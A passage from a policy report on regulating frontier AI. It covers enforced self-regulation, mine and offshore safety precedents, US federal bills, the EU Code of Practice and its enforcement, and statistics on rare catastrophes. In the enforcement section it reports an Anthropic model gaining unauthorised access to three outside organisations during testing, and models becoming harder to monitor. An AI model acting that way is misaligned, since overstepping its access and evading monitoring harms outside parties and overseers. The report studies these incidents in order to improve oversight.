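4. If managers overrule the group, its director must tell the agency. A director who fails to do so commits a crime.
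5. The agency audits the group, checks how often the company disciplines offenders, and makes some inspections of its own.
6. Breaking an approved rule is an offence, which the government can prosecute.

The duty to report would have mattered at OpenAI, where two employees warned executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in. Under Braithwaite's model, if executives had rejected such a warning from the compliance group, the group's director would have had to tell the agency. The group's routine reports would stay confidential as long as managers followed its advice, so that its staff could write frankly.

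### The advantages and weaknesses Braithwaite named

Braithwaite listed eleven advantages of company-written rules. Rules for a single company can be simpler and more specific, can change faster, and can leave room for new methods. They would cover more dangers, because large companies already had internal rules on hazards that governments had not regulated. Managers would feel more committed to rules they wrote, staff would follow one rulebook instead of two, and business would bear more of the cost. Internal inspectors would catch more offenders, and companies would discipline more of them. Prosecutors would win more cases because specific rules leave less to argue about. Managers would usually find it easier to obey compliance directors than to fight them.

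Braithwaite's claims for this approach were mostly predictions. He drew on interviews with over 200 senior executives at fifty multinational companies, who had reasons to speak well of their own inspectors. But he was frank about the approach's weaknesses.

| Weakness | Braithwaite's answer |
|---|---|
| The agency has far more rules to approve | Most approvals would be routine, and savings on enforcement would outweigh the cost |
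| Companies can win officials over in private talks | Set national minimum standards and let local people object |
| Companies face delay and paperwork | They save money by following one simpler rulebook |
| Courts may not treat private rules as law | They already do in some industries |
| Different rules for different firms weaken the law's moral force | More convictions would strengthen it |
| Companies gain power over their employees | They already punish staff, and approval adds a public check |
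| Companies write loopholes into their rules | Complicated government rules have loopholes too |
| Managers cannot always make staff obey | Staff take a company's order more seriously when the law backs it |
| No compliance group is fully independent | Let compliance staff control its budgets and promotions, and prosecute directors who hide violations |

Braithwaite admitted he had "no satisfactory answer" to the problem of loopholes. This weakness is serious for frontier AI because a developer's lawyers and engineers will understand its rules better than the officials who review them.

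### Mine plans

American coal mining came close to the model. Mine operators write their own ventilation and roof-support plans, and the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) approves them. Officials told Braithwaite that most approvals took a couple of working days, though an innovative plan could take thirty. About 90% of dust-control plans were MSHA questionnaires that the company had filled in.

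Approval was more than a formality in some cases. Protests by local miners forced MSHA to withdraw its approval of several roof plans. Courts also convicted companies in cases based partly on breaches of approved plans. An official of the Vanhoose Coal Company went to prison for sixty days after a roof fall killed a miner.

The risk of death for each American coal miner fell by about a third between 1980 and 2000, and better machinery probably explains some of that. Total deaths fell further, from 133 to 38, because the workforce also more than halved.

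Two later disasters show how approval can fail. In 2007 a collapse at the Crandall Canyon mine in Utah killed six miners, and another collapse killed three rescuers. MSHA had approved the operator's plan for removing the pillars of coal that held up the roof. The plan relied on a flawed analysis by the operator's consultants. The Labor Department's inspector general found that MSHA could not show that approving the plan had been the right decision.

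In 2010, an explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia. The operator had broken its approved roof plan. It had also recorded hazards in its internal reports but left them out of the official safety book. Under Braithwaite's model, an agency relies on a company's own records, so it can miss this kind of deception.

### Offshore safety cases after Piper Alpha

In July 1988, explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that the operator of every British offshore installation write a safety case, and the government made this compulsory in 1992. In it, the operator must identify what could cause a major accident and show that it has made the risk as low as reasonably practicable, which roughly means that any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth.

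An operator cannot run an offshore platform until the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, accepts its safety case. The operator must then follow the procedures it described in the safety case, and it needs HSE's acceptance again before making a material change.

The best evidence for this approach comes from the American commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster. It found that between 2004 and 2009 offshore workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in American waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. American regulators relied more on prescriptive rules. The comparison is suggestive, but not all European countries use the British system, and the work and weather also differ between the two regions.

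Britain's record is mixed. Serious oil and gas leaks fell to 61 in 2008–09, the lowest number since HSE took over offshore safety, then rose to 85 a year later. When HSE inspected nearly 100 installations between 2004 and 2007, it found that many operators had neglected maintenance, even though it had accepted their safety cases.

Companies can also write safety documents without properly examining the risks, and regulators can approve them without checking them carefully. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, an inquiry found that the engineers who wrote its safety case had assumed it was safe because it had flown for so long. American officials approved BP's plan for responding to oil spills in the Gulf of Mexico even though it listed walruses among the local wildlife and named an expert who had died years earlier.

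Approval therefore seems to help when officials can test a company's reasoning, but it adds little when they only check that a document is complete.

### The biological weapons rule before an agency

Suppose the developer in the running example submits its rule for approval. An agency could demand more precise and more cautious wording.

| Word in the rule | What the developer might propose | What the agency could demand |
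|---|---|---|
| "Novice" | Someone with no scientific training | Biology students as well |
| "Real help" | The novice completes every step needed for a weapon | A set increase in success at harmless laboratory tasks that need similar skills |
| "The model" | The version customers will use | A version that does not refuse, with good tools and expert prompts |
| "Shows" | A statistically significant increase | Evidence that rules out a large increase |
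| "Pass" | Company staff cannot break the safeguards in a day | Outside experts cannot break them in several weeks |

To choose these terms well, officials would need to know which steps in making a weapon most novices fail at, what people can already achieve with a search engine, and how much more the model helps when prompts are better. Officials may know more than the developer about the weapons, since some of that information is classified. They would know less about the model, so the agency would need to run some tests of its own.

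The word "shows" in the developer's rule could matter most. Suppose 10% of novices succeed at a laboratory task with a search engine and 20% succeed with the model. A trial with 20 people in each group would find no statistically significant difference at least 85% of the time. The developer would need about 200 people in each group to detect the increase 80% of the time. Under the rule's wording, a small trial would therefore be the cheapest way to get permission to release the model.

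If the agency instead made the developer rule out a doubling, a small trial would not be enough. Even if 10% succeeded in both groups of 20, the true increase could plausibly be as high as 19 percentage points. With 200 in each group and the same success rates, the developer could rule out an increase of more than about 6 points.

Breaking an approved rule would be an offence even if nobody was hurt. Braithwaite describes a similar case, in which an American appeals court upheld penalties against Chrysler for departing from the specifications in its emissions certificate. The company had argued that its cars still met the federal limits.

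### Changing the rule

Developers can currently revise their frameworks without a regulator's approval. Anthropic, for example, dropped its pause commitment in version 3.0 of its policy. It cited the collective action problem, and also said that its tests often gave ambiguous results, that the US government had become hostile to regulation, and that no company could meet the strictest security requirements without government help. In its place, Anthropic promised a public roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports.

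In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI did, so its safeguards would prevent less harm. The company promised to confirm first that the risk had changed, to announce any adjustment, and to stay more protective than the rival.

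Both companies' reasons may be sound, but each company decides for itself whether they are. In Braithwaite's model, Anthropic would have had to keep its pause commitment until an agency approved the change. The agency could have refused or required every developer to adopt the same commitment, which would have addressed much of Anthropic's concern about American rivals. It could also accept OpenAI's clause on the condition that officials decide when a rival's release has changed the risk.

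A sensible procedure would let a developer tighten a rule as soon as it files the change but make it wait for approval to loosen one. Some changes would tighten a rule in some ways and loosen it in others. For example, a developer might replace a safeguard with a new one that works better against most attackers but worse against experts. The agency would have to treat that change as a loosening until it had reviewed it.

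### Approving a protocol and approving a model

When the agency approves the rule in the running example, it approves a protocol for how the developer will test models and what the developer will do with the results. This approval does not mean the agency has judged any particular model safe. The developer applies the protocol itself, and the agency checks afterwards that it did.

Approving a model means deciding whether the developer can release it. This protects people better than approving the developer's protocol if the developer misapplies the protocol or the protocol overlooks a danger. But officials must decide when the developer most wants to launch, and their decision comes too late for dangers that arise during training or internal use.

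The agency could approve the protocol months before the model was ready, so this step would not delay the model's release. For the most dangerous capabilities, it could then approve the model too. In its informal reviews of new models in 2026, the US government took on the job of approving models but not protocols.

### The three federal proposals

Hashim and colleagues compare the three bills now before Congress or in draft, each of which would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department.

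| | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, as revised | SAFE AI Act, discussion draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the safety standard? | The regulator decides what a model needs for approval | No binding federal standard | The government |
| Who tests? | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Who can block a model? | The regulator, by withholding approval | The government | The Commerce Secretary |
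| Does every covered model need approval before release? | Yes | No | It must meet the government's standards |

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would license models rather than approve developers' frameworks. Schiff (2026) argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that Congress had already failed on social media by leaving companies to regulate themselves, and called for independent monitors inside every AI company.

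The FRONTIER Act leaves developers the most freedom. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from Rep. Trahan's office, the July version would have the government license the verification organisations, and developers could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A breach lasting 100 days could therefore cost $100 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI endorsed the plan for outside reviews in September. According to CSIS, OpenAI once openly advocated licensing for powerful models.

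The SAFE AI Act has one provision that resembles enforced self-regulation. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) require companies to "specify ... and adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Each company would set its own limit and be legally bound by it. Hashim and colleagues think the provision would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Under Braithwaite's model, the regulator could also reject a limit that was too generous.

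Supporters disagree about who should do the testing. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, defends private verifiers by arguing that the necessary tests do not exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that with only about five frontier labs, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private testing industry from scratch. That seems right for the decision to block a model, though officials would still need outside specialists to help design the tests.

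### Are there enough expert officials?

*Check Before Launch*, by the centrist think tank Third Way, reports that CAISI has a budget of $15 million and says this is too little to assess models systematically. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that requiring tests before release is effective only if CAISI has enough staff to keep up.

Approving protocols is more manageable. Suppose six developers each submit ten rules a year, and each rule takes thirty working days to review, as an innovative mine plan does. The reviews would take 1,800 working days a year, which would require about eight full-time reviewers. AI rules may be harder to judge. METR's study of research acceleration at Anthropic took about 140 working days to answer one main question, and at that rate the agency would need nearly forty reviewers.

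A government can afford either number. Hiring people who could have spotted the flaw in the Crandall Canyon analysis is harder, because AI companies pay them far more. Until an agency can hire such people, it should probably review only the few rules that cover the most serious dangers.

### Approval as a legal shield

A developer whose model caused a disaster could tell a court that officials had approved its rules. This defence can succeed. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that federal approval of a medical device protected its maker from most claims under state law. After the 2010 explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine, the mining company's chief executive blamed ventilation changes that the federal mine safety regulator had required.

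Britain's Health and Safety Executive tries to avoid the problem by "accepting" safety cases instead of approving them, and the operator remains responsible for safety. An AI law could do the same and state that acceptance is no defence against a claim for damages. It would be unfair for the agency to fine a developer for following a rule the agency had accepted, but victims could still recover their losses if the developer had been careless. A developer that hid test results should also lose its protection from fines.

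### Delay

Approval can be slow, especially if outsiders take part. Braithwaite cites figures from 1973, when the Atomic Energy Commission took an average of six months to approve a nuclear construction permit if only the applicant participated, and 29 months if an outside party had full standing. Developers could release several generations of AI models in 29 months, so a public interest group's right to object would need strict deadlines.

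But if the agency's silence counted as approval after a deadline, a developer could submit a long and complicated rule and wait for the deadline to pass. It would be safer to keep the old rule in force until the agency decided, and to give the agency an emergency power to approve urgent fixes to the rules. Developers would still complain about the wait, with some justification if foreign rivals faced none.

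### Different rules for different firms

If the agency negotiates with each developer separately, one may get easier terms than another. Braithwaite thought such differences could be useful. He cited work by Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser showing that tightening a uniform standard can worsen overall performance, because some firms will find it cheaper to break the rule. An agency could avoid this by setting stricter rules for firms that can comply cheaply.

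That argument suits pollution better than biological weapons, since an attacker would choose the developer with the most lenient rules. Braithwaite himself wanted some standards to be the same everywhere. He thought the limit on coal dust should be national and non-negotiable, and that mines that couldn't meet it should close.

For frontier AI, the agency could likewise set one definition of "real help" for every developer and let each propose its own safeguards. A company that runs its models only on its own computers could rely on monitoring its users. A company that publishes its weights could not rely on monitoring, so it would have to show that its safeguards still worked after outsiders tried to remove them.

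## The EU Code of Practice as co-regulation

The European Union comes closer than any American state to the approval that Braithwaite wanted. Its AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 describes one way to meet them. Developers of the most advanced models who sign the Code write their own safety frameworks and send them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The AI Office can object to a framework, but developers do not need its approval before releasing a model.

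### The law behind the Code

The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to test it with state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from attack. It does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is acceptable. Article 56 therefore requires the AI Office to encourage and help draw up codes of practice that supply the detail.

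Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* offers signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty than developers have if they prove compliance in other ways. The Act also lets the Commission consider a developer's commitments under a code when it sets a fine. However, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Under the Act, only a formal European technical standard can create a legal presumption that a developer complies.

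A developer that does not sign the Code must demonstrate compliance "through other means", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. In its guidance, the Commission warns that such a developer may receive more requests for information and suggests that it compare its own measures with the Code's, which makes the Code a benchmark for non-signatories too.

### Who wrote the Code

The Commission appointed independent experts to draft the Code. Three chairs, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and Matthias Samwald, wrote the Safety and Security chapter with six vice-chairs, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). One vice-chair, Markus Anderljung, had co-written the proposal to start with broad principles and replace some of them with rules later. One working group covered transparency and copyright, and three covered how to assess systemic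 risk, how to reduce it technically, and how companies should govern it. Hill's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that nearly 1,000 people took part. The chairs published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. The final version came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline.

Developers had better access than most other participants because they could attend separate workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, complained that this gave the largest companies a structural advantage. The Act partly explains the difference, since it lets the AI Office invite developers to take part in drawing up a code, while civil society and academics "may support the process". Developers also had information the drafters needed, but they had an interest in the result.

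The sharpest dispute was about which risks every developer must assess. The first draft listed six, including large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, the compulsory list had only four risks, and discrimination had moved to an optional list. Reporters Without Borders left the process in protest because the draft did not protect access to reliable information. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected that a code should not narrow the law. The final version kept the four compulsory risks but required developers to consider a wider list, including threats to fundamental rights, when identifying other risks. A developer must now consider discrimination but may conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind.

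The drafters also dropped performance indicators in the third draft, then cut the safety commitments from sixteen in that draft to ten in the final text. Some of these cuts only merged overlapping commitments, but others weakened them. Protection of staff from retaliation had been a separate commitment, but the final text merely lists it as an example of a healthy risk culture.

Industry still found the Code too demanding. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. More than forty European companies, including Mistral, asked the EU to delay parts of the Act itself, although Mistral then signed the Code. Most of the known changes went in the direction industry wanted, but lobbying may not have caused them, since the chairs also wanted a text short enough to use. In early August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board, on which the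 member states sit, judged the Code adequate.

### The Code against the EU's own definition

The European Parliament, Council and Commission's *Interinstitutional agreement on better law-making* (2003) defined co-regulation as a mechanism in which a legislative act entrusts recognised parties in a field with achieving the legislature's objectives. Those parties can be businesses, employers and unions, non-governmental organisations or associations. The agreement also set conditions for using co-regulation. A 2016 agreement replaced it without repeating the definition, so the definition is still a useful test but no longer binding.

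| Part of the definition or condition | Does the Code meet it? |
|---|---|
| A legislative act defines the objectives | Yes, mainly in Articles 53 and 55 |
| The act entrusts recognised parties with achieving them | Partly: independent experts wrote the Code, and developers carry it out |
| The act sets the scope of the arrangement | Yes: Article 56 lists what a code must cover |
| The Commission verifies that the result complies with the law | Yes, through its assessment of adequacy |
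| The act says what happens if the arrangement fails | Yes: the Commission could write common rules itself |
| Fundamental rights and important political choices are not at stake | Doubtful |

The second row is only a partial match because the 2003 agreement was designed for an industry negotiating its own rules, whereas experts chosen by the Commission wrote the Code. This makes the Code more independent of industry than ordinary co-regulation, but also means that no industry body is responsible for making members comply.

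The last row poses a harder problem. How much catastrophic risk the public should bear is surely an important political choice, and the Act leaves much of it to the Code and to developers. Read strictly, the 2003 agreement would have barred the EU from using co-regulation here.

Parliament wanted firm control over co-regulation from the start. The committee report summarised in the European Parliament's *Better law making. Interinstitutional agreement* recommended that Parliament reject co-regulation laws without explicit provisions for verification and for a "call-back mechanism", which would let legislators take back the task of regulating. Under the AI Act, the Commission holds most of that power. Co-regulation saw little use for years after the report, and Verbruggen (2017), in *Private Regulation in EU Better Regulation*, concluded that the EU's ambition to encourage private regulation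 had "remained a paper reality".

### From framework to model report

The Safety and Security chapter sets out a process that a developer repeats for each new model. The full text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

1. The developer writes a framework and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. It must confirm the framework at least two weeks before it releases the model.
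2. It identifies risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
3. It tests the model, works out how each risk could lead to harm, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
4. It compares the results with the risk tiers and acceptance criteria in its framework, allowing a safety margin.
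5. If a risk is unacceptable, it holds back or restricts the model, adds safeguards and assesses the risks again.
6. By the time of release, it sends the AI Office a Model Report that explains why the risks are acceptable and what would make that conclusion wrong.
7. It reviews the framework at least once a year, and normally updates the report on its most capable models at least every six months.

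In the Code's glossary, "confirming" the framework in the first step means only that it has been through the company's own approval procedure, not that an official has approved it.

The AI Office may also receive the full Model Report after customers can already use the model. A developer can send the report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim version and the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith. However, the report must include at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more, so its officials can check some of the evidence themselves. California's officials cannot do this with the summaries they receive.

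### What the Code fixes and what the developer chooses

| Subject | Fixed by the Code | Left to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Four that every signatory must assess | Whether others are systemic |
| Risk tiers | Measurable, based on capabilities, with at least one the model has not reached | Where each tier begins |
| Acceptable risk | Written criteria, a justification and a safety margin | How much risk to accept and how large the margin is |
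| Testing | State-of-the-art methods, including open-ended tests | Which tests to use |
| Security | Protection against insiders and a defined type of outside attacker | Other measures that achieve the same protection |
| Release | Only if the risks are acceptable | The judgement that they are |
| Serious incidents | Deadlines for reporting | What to change afterwards |

The Code is most specific about security, where it describes outside attackers roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. It is least specific about how much risk is acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers decide this themselves but have to fix their criteria in advance.

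In the running example, biological weapons are a compulsory risk, so every signatory would need a rule about them. The developer would still choose the point at which help becomes "real help", but that point would have to be measurable. The safety margin would have to allow for the possibility that testers failed to bring out everything the model can do, so the developer could not simply treat an inconclusive test as permission to release.

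Other terms depend on what the industry does. The Code defines "best practice" as methods accepted among developers of these models, and "state of the art" as research and technology that goes beyond best practice. The latter gives the AI Office a reason to demand more than companies already do, which would counter the tendency for firms' own habits to define compliance. METR (2025) has published a template framework, based mainly on the chapter, with blanks for companies to fill in. The template helps small developers, but it also makes it easy to produce a framework that looks complete.

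### Who signed and who refused

The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code. They include most of the leading Western developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The others are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, IBM, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

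Meta publicly refused to sign, and the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not signatories. The Act still applies to any of them that puts a covered model on the European market, whereas the Seoul commitments and the White House accord bind nobody who stays out. The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the Code consistently. It could help officials notice when one company interprets the Code more leniently than its rivals.

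### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

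The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $40 billion in revenue, the maximum is $1.2 billion, three times the fine that would cancel the gain from skipping a safety test in the earlier calculation. The maximum fine is therefore large enough to deter a developer from skipping the test, provided that the Commission finds out and is willing to impose it.

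The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies received them. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. In July 2025, the Code's chairs had called for a dedicated whistleblower channel.

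OpenAI soon faced closer questioning about the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic about a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Citing Euronews, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but officials found them insufficient and sent formal requests. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked in November how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor.

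On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could begin in December or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). By 6 December the Commission had opened neither. A spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies.

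### Does the Act cover a model still in testing?

Any case against the two companies could fail because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Huxiu's commentary calls this a structural gap, because the most dangerous behaviour can occur in a model the company has not released. Some of the lawyers Constantin cites also think the Act does not cover testing.

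The Commission can point to Article 55, which requires developers to assess risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. According to Euractiv, OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the Act. That notification is weak evidence that the Act applies, since a cautious company would report whether or not it did, and under the Code, reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing.

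The case would be stronger if the company later sold the same model in Europe, because the assessment required before release should have covered what happened in testing. If the model never reached the market, the exemption looks like a serious obstacle.

The Code is clearer than the Act on this point. Its signatories, which include OpenAI and Anthropic, recognise that they should manage risks during development "before and after" a model goes on the market, and promise to proceed with development only if the risks are acceptable. But the Commission fines companies for breaking the Act, not the Code, so if the lawyers are right, nobody can enforce some of the Code's promises about testing.

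Staffing is another limit. The Code's chairs wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, even though they assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. In November 2026 several campaign groups and researchers, including Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They asked for the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results, and for officials to use every step from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Officials will find it hard to justify a fine if they cannot check what a developer has reported.

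### The disinformation code

The EU has turned a voluntary code into part of a legal regime before. In 2018 Facebook, Google, Twitter and others signed a Code of Practice on Disinformation, which no legislation backed. They promised, among other things, to act against fake accounts and make political advertising more transparent. In 2020 the Commission found that companies applied the code unevenly and that it lacked common indicators and independent monitoring. A stronger version followed in 2022, with 44 commitments and 128 measures, but each company could choose which to accept.

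The Digital Services Act, passed the same year, required the largest platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks. In February 2025 the Commission and the national regulators endorsed the disinformation code as a code of conduct under that law, with effect from July. Following the code is now one way for a platform to show that it is reducing the risk of disinformation. Independent auditors check each year whether the largest platforms keep the commitments they accepted.

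Several platforms dropped commitments before the change took effect, apparently because those commitments would soon have consequences. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin research group, found that the largest platforms had cut the number of measures they accepted by nearly a third, with fact-checking among the main losses.

The AI Code is better protected against this because it had a law behind it from the first day and companies sign whole chapters instead of choosing single measures. A signatory could still lower its ambitions when it writes its own framework, which contains the important numbers. The AI Code also lacks the disinformation code's yearly independent audit of whether signatories keep their commitments, because the AI Act does not require one.

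A company outside a voluntary code is still bound by the law. Twitter, now X, withdrew from the disinformation code in 2023, and in December 2025 the Commission fined it €120 million under the Digital Services Act for breaches unrelated to its withdrawal. The AI Act likewise binds Meta, which did not sign the Code of Practice.

### Which type of regulation is it?

"Co-regulation" is the best available term for the Code itself because of how the Code was made. Legislators set the goals, experts and interested parties worked out the details, and public authorities judged whether the result was adequate. This fits the 2003 definition reasonably well, except for the condition about political choices.

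Meta-regulation describes how the Code governs a particular model much better than co-regulation does. A developer writes its own framework, sets its own risk tiers and decides for itself whether a risk is acceptable, while the AI Office presses it to do this carefully. These are the decisions that matter most for safety. Calling the whole arrangement co-regulation could suggest that public authorities helped decide how much risk is acceptable, when they have mostly left that to each company.

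Enforced self-regulation would require the AI Office to approve each framework and the law to punish departures from it, and neither happens routinely. But the Commission can demand changes after reading a framework, which gives developers that expect such demands a reason to agree on their risk tiers with officials beforehand, and in practice that could come close to approval.

Article 93 of the Act goes further. If the Commission has serious concerns about a systemic risk, the developer can offer its own measures to reduce it, and the Commission can make them legally binding. The firm would then have written a rule that a regulator accepted, and breaking it could presumably lead to a fine. This is very close to Braithwaite's model, applied to one company and one risk at a time. The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic could end in such an agreement, for instance on how each company isolates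 its models during testing, unless the research exemption stops them first.

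## Catastrophes too rare to observe

The EU Code makes each developer estimate how likely its model is to cause a catastrophe. As far as anyone knows, no frontier model has caused one, so nobody can check these estimates against experience. Theorists of firm-written rules draw opposite conclusions from this.

The argument in favour of such rules builds on Coglianese and Lazer's conditions for regulating firms at the planning stage:

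1. A regulator cannot measure how close a developer has come to causing a catastrophe.
2. It therefore cannot set a performance standard for catastrophic risk.
3. It cannot prescribe the right precautions either, because only the developer knows its systems well enough.
4. It should therefore make the developer plan, and let it choose the precautions.

The argument against comes from research on industry bodies and voluntary clubs:

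1. Self-regulation works only if somebody can see which firms are shirking.
2. A careless developer looks just like a careful one until a catastrophe happens.
3. Other members of an industry body, customers and regulators therefore cannot tell a good plan from a bad one.
4. Shirking goes unpunished, so the plans will be weak.

Both arguments start from the fact that nobody can observe the outcome. That is a good reason not to regulate by results, but it also means a regulator cannot use results to check whether a developer's plan is any good.

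Regulators set performance tests for many dangerous products. Coglianese and Crum accept that an AI-assisted braking system could face the same test as any other brakes. They think such tests are harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because people use it for many different things. Regulators can't instead wait to see how often models cause catastrophes, because catastrophes are too rare for their frequency to be estimated reliably.

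### What a clean record can show

A model-year is one frontier model in use for one year. Suppose every model has the same chance, *p*, of causing a catastrophe each year, and that the years are independent. The chance of getting through *n* model-years without a catastrophe is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

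(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The approximation is slightly too high for short records, so the table uses the exact formula.

| Model-years without a catastrophe | 95% upper bound on the yearly rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Thirty model-years without a catastrophe cannot exclude a yearly risk of 9% per model. Excluding a risk of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 such model-years, or three centuries if ten frontier models are in use at a time. Even that risk would be high, since ten such models would cause about one catastrophe a century.

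A clean record is also almost useless for telling developers apart. Suppose a careful developer runs a catastrophe risk of 1 in 1,000 each year and a careless one runs a risk of 1 in 100. After ten years, the careful developer has a 99% chance of a clean record and the careless one has a 90% chance. An observer who initially thought a developer was equally likely to be careful or careless would, after ten clean years, be only 52% confident that it was careful.

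In practice, a clean record is even weaker evidence because model-years are not independent. Developers replace their models within months, each new model can do things the old one could not, and attackers learn. Ten clean years with models too weak to help anyone make a biological weapon are no evidence about a model that can. If ten companies build products on the same model, one flaw affects them all, so a clean year at all ten may be little better evidence than a clean year at one.

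If only the current model's record counts, six months of use without a catastrophe cannot rule out an average of five catastrophes a year. Nobody thinks the risk is that high, but the reasons for thinking it is lower have to come from outside that record.

### How nuclear regulators use near misses

Nuclear regulators have the same problem, because reactors rarely melt down. They instead study precursor events, which are lesser failures or near misses that show how a catastrophe could happen. Carroll (2004), in *Knowledge Management in High-Hazard Industries*, defines accident precursors as events that must occur for an accident to happen. A meltdown requires several failures in sequence, and the early ones are much more common than meltdowns.

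The simplest measure is the number of unplanned shutdowns. According to the NRC's *Inspection Manual by Cornerstone*, the regulator steps up its oversight when a reactor has more than three in 7,000 hours of operation, typically about a year. More than six bring a stronger response, and more than 25 count as unacceptable performance.

The NRC also learns about the risk of meltdowns from events that did not cause one, by estimating how likely each serious event was to damage a reactor's core. Suppose a plant loses its outside power supply, and core damage would then require two diesel generators and a steam-driven pump to fail as well. If each has a 1 in 50 chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance of core damage is 1 in 125,000. If one generator was already broken, the chance is 1 in 2,500.

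*U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) describes how analysts screen events across the nuclear industry for precursors to core damage. To count as a precursor, an event normally has to raise the chance of core damage by at least one in a million. Plants filed 165 event reports in 2024. Analysts screened out 141, studied the other 24, and identified ten precursors in total, including one that inspectors had found without any report from the plant.

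An event at Watts Bar in Tennessee did not qualify. An operator closed the wrong valve, which disabled a cooling system while its backup was out for maintenance, and reopened the valve four minutes later. A loss of outside power at the South Texas plant did qualify, because it had about a four in a million chance of ending in core damage.

Regulators need to weigh such events by risk as well as count them. Two of the 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024 accounted for about 65% of the total risk. A regulator that gave every near miss equal attention would have spent most of its time on the other 72, which together accounted for about 35%.

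A precursor is also useless if nobody acts on it. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators who misread their instruments cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer warned that the same mistake could be far worse at full power, but the warning did not reach other plants. Eighteen months later much the same sequence melted part of the core at Three Mile Island.

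### Could AI incidents and tests do the same job?

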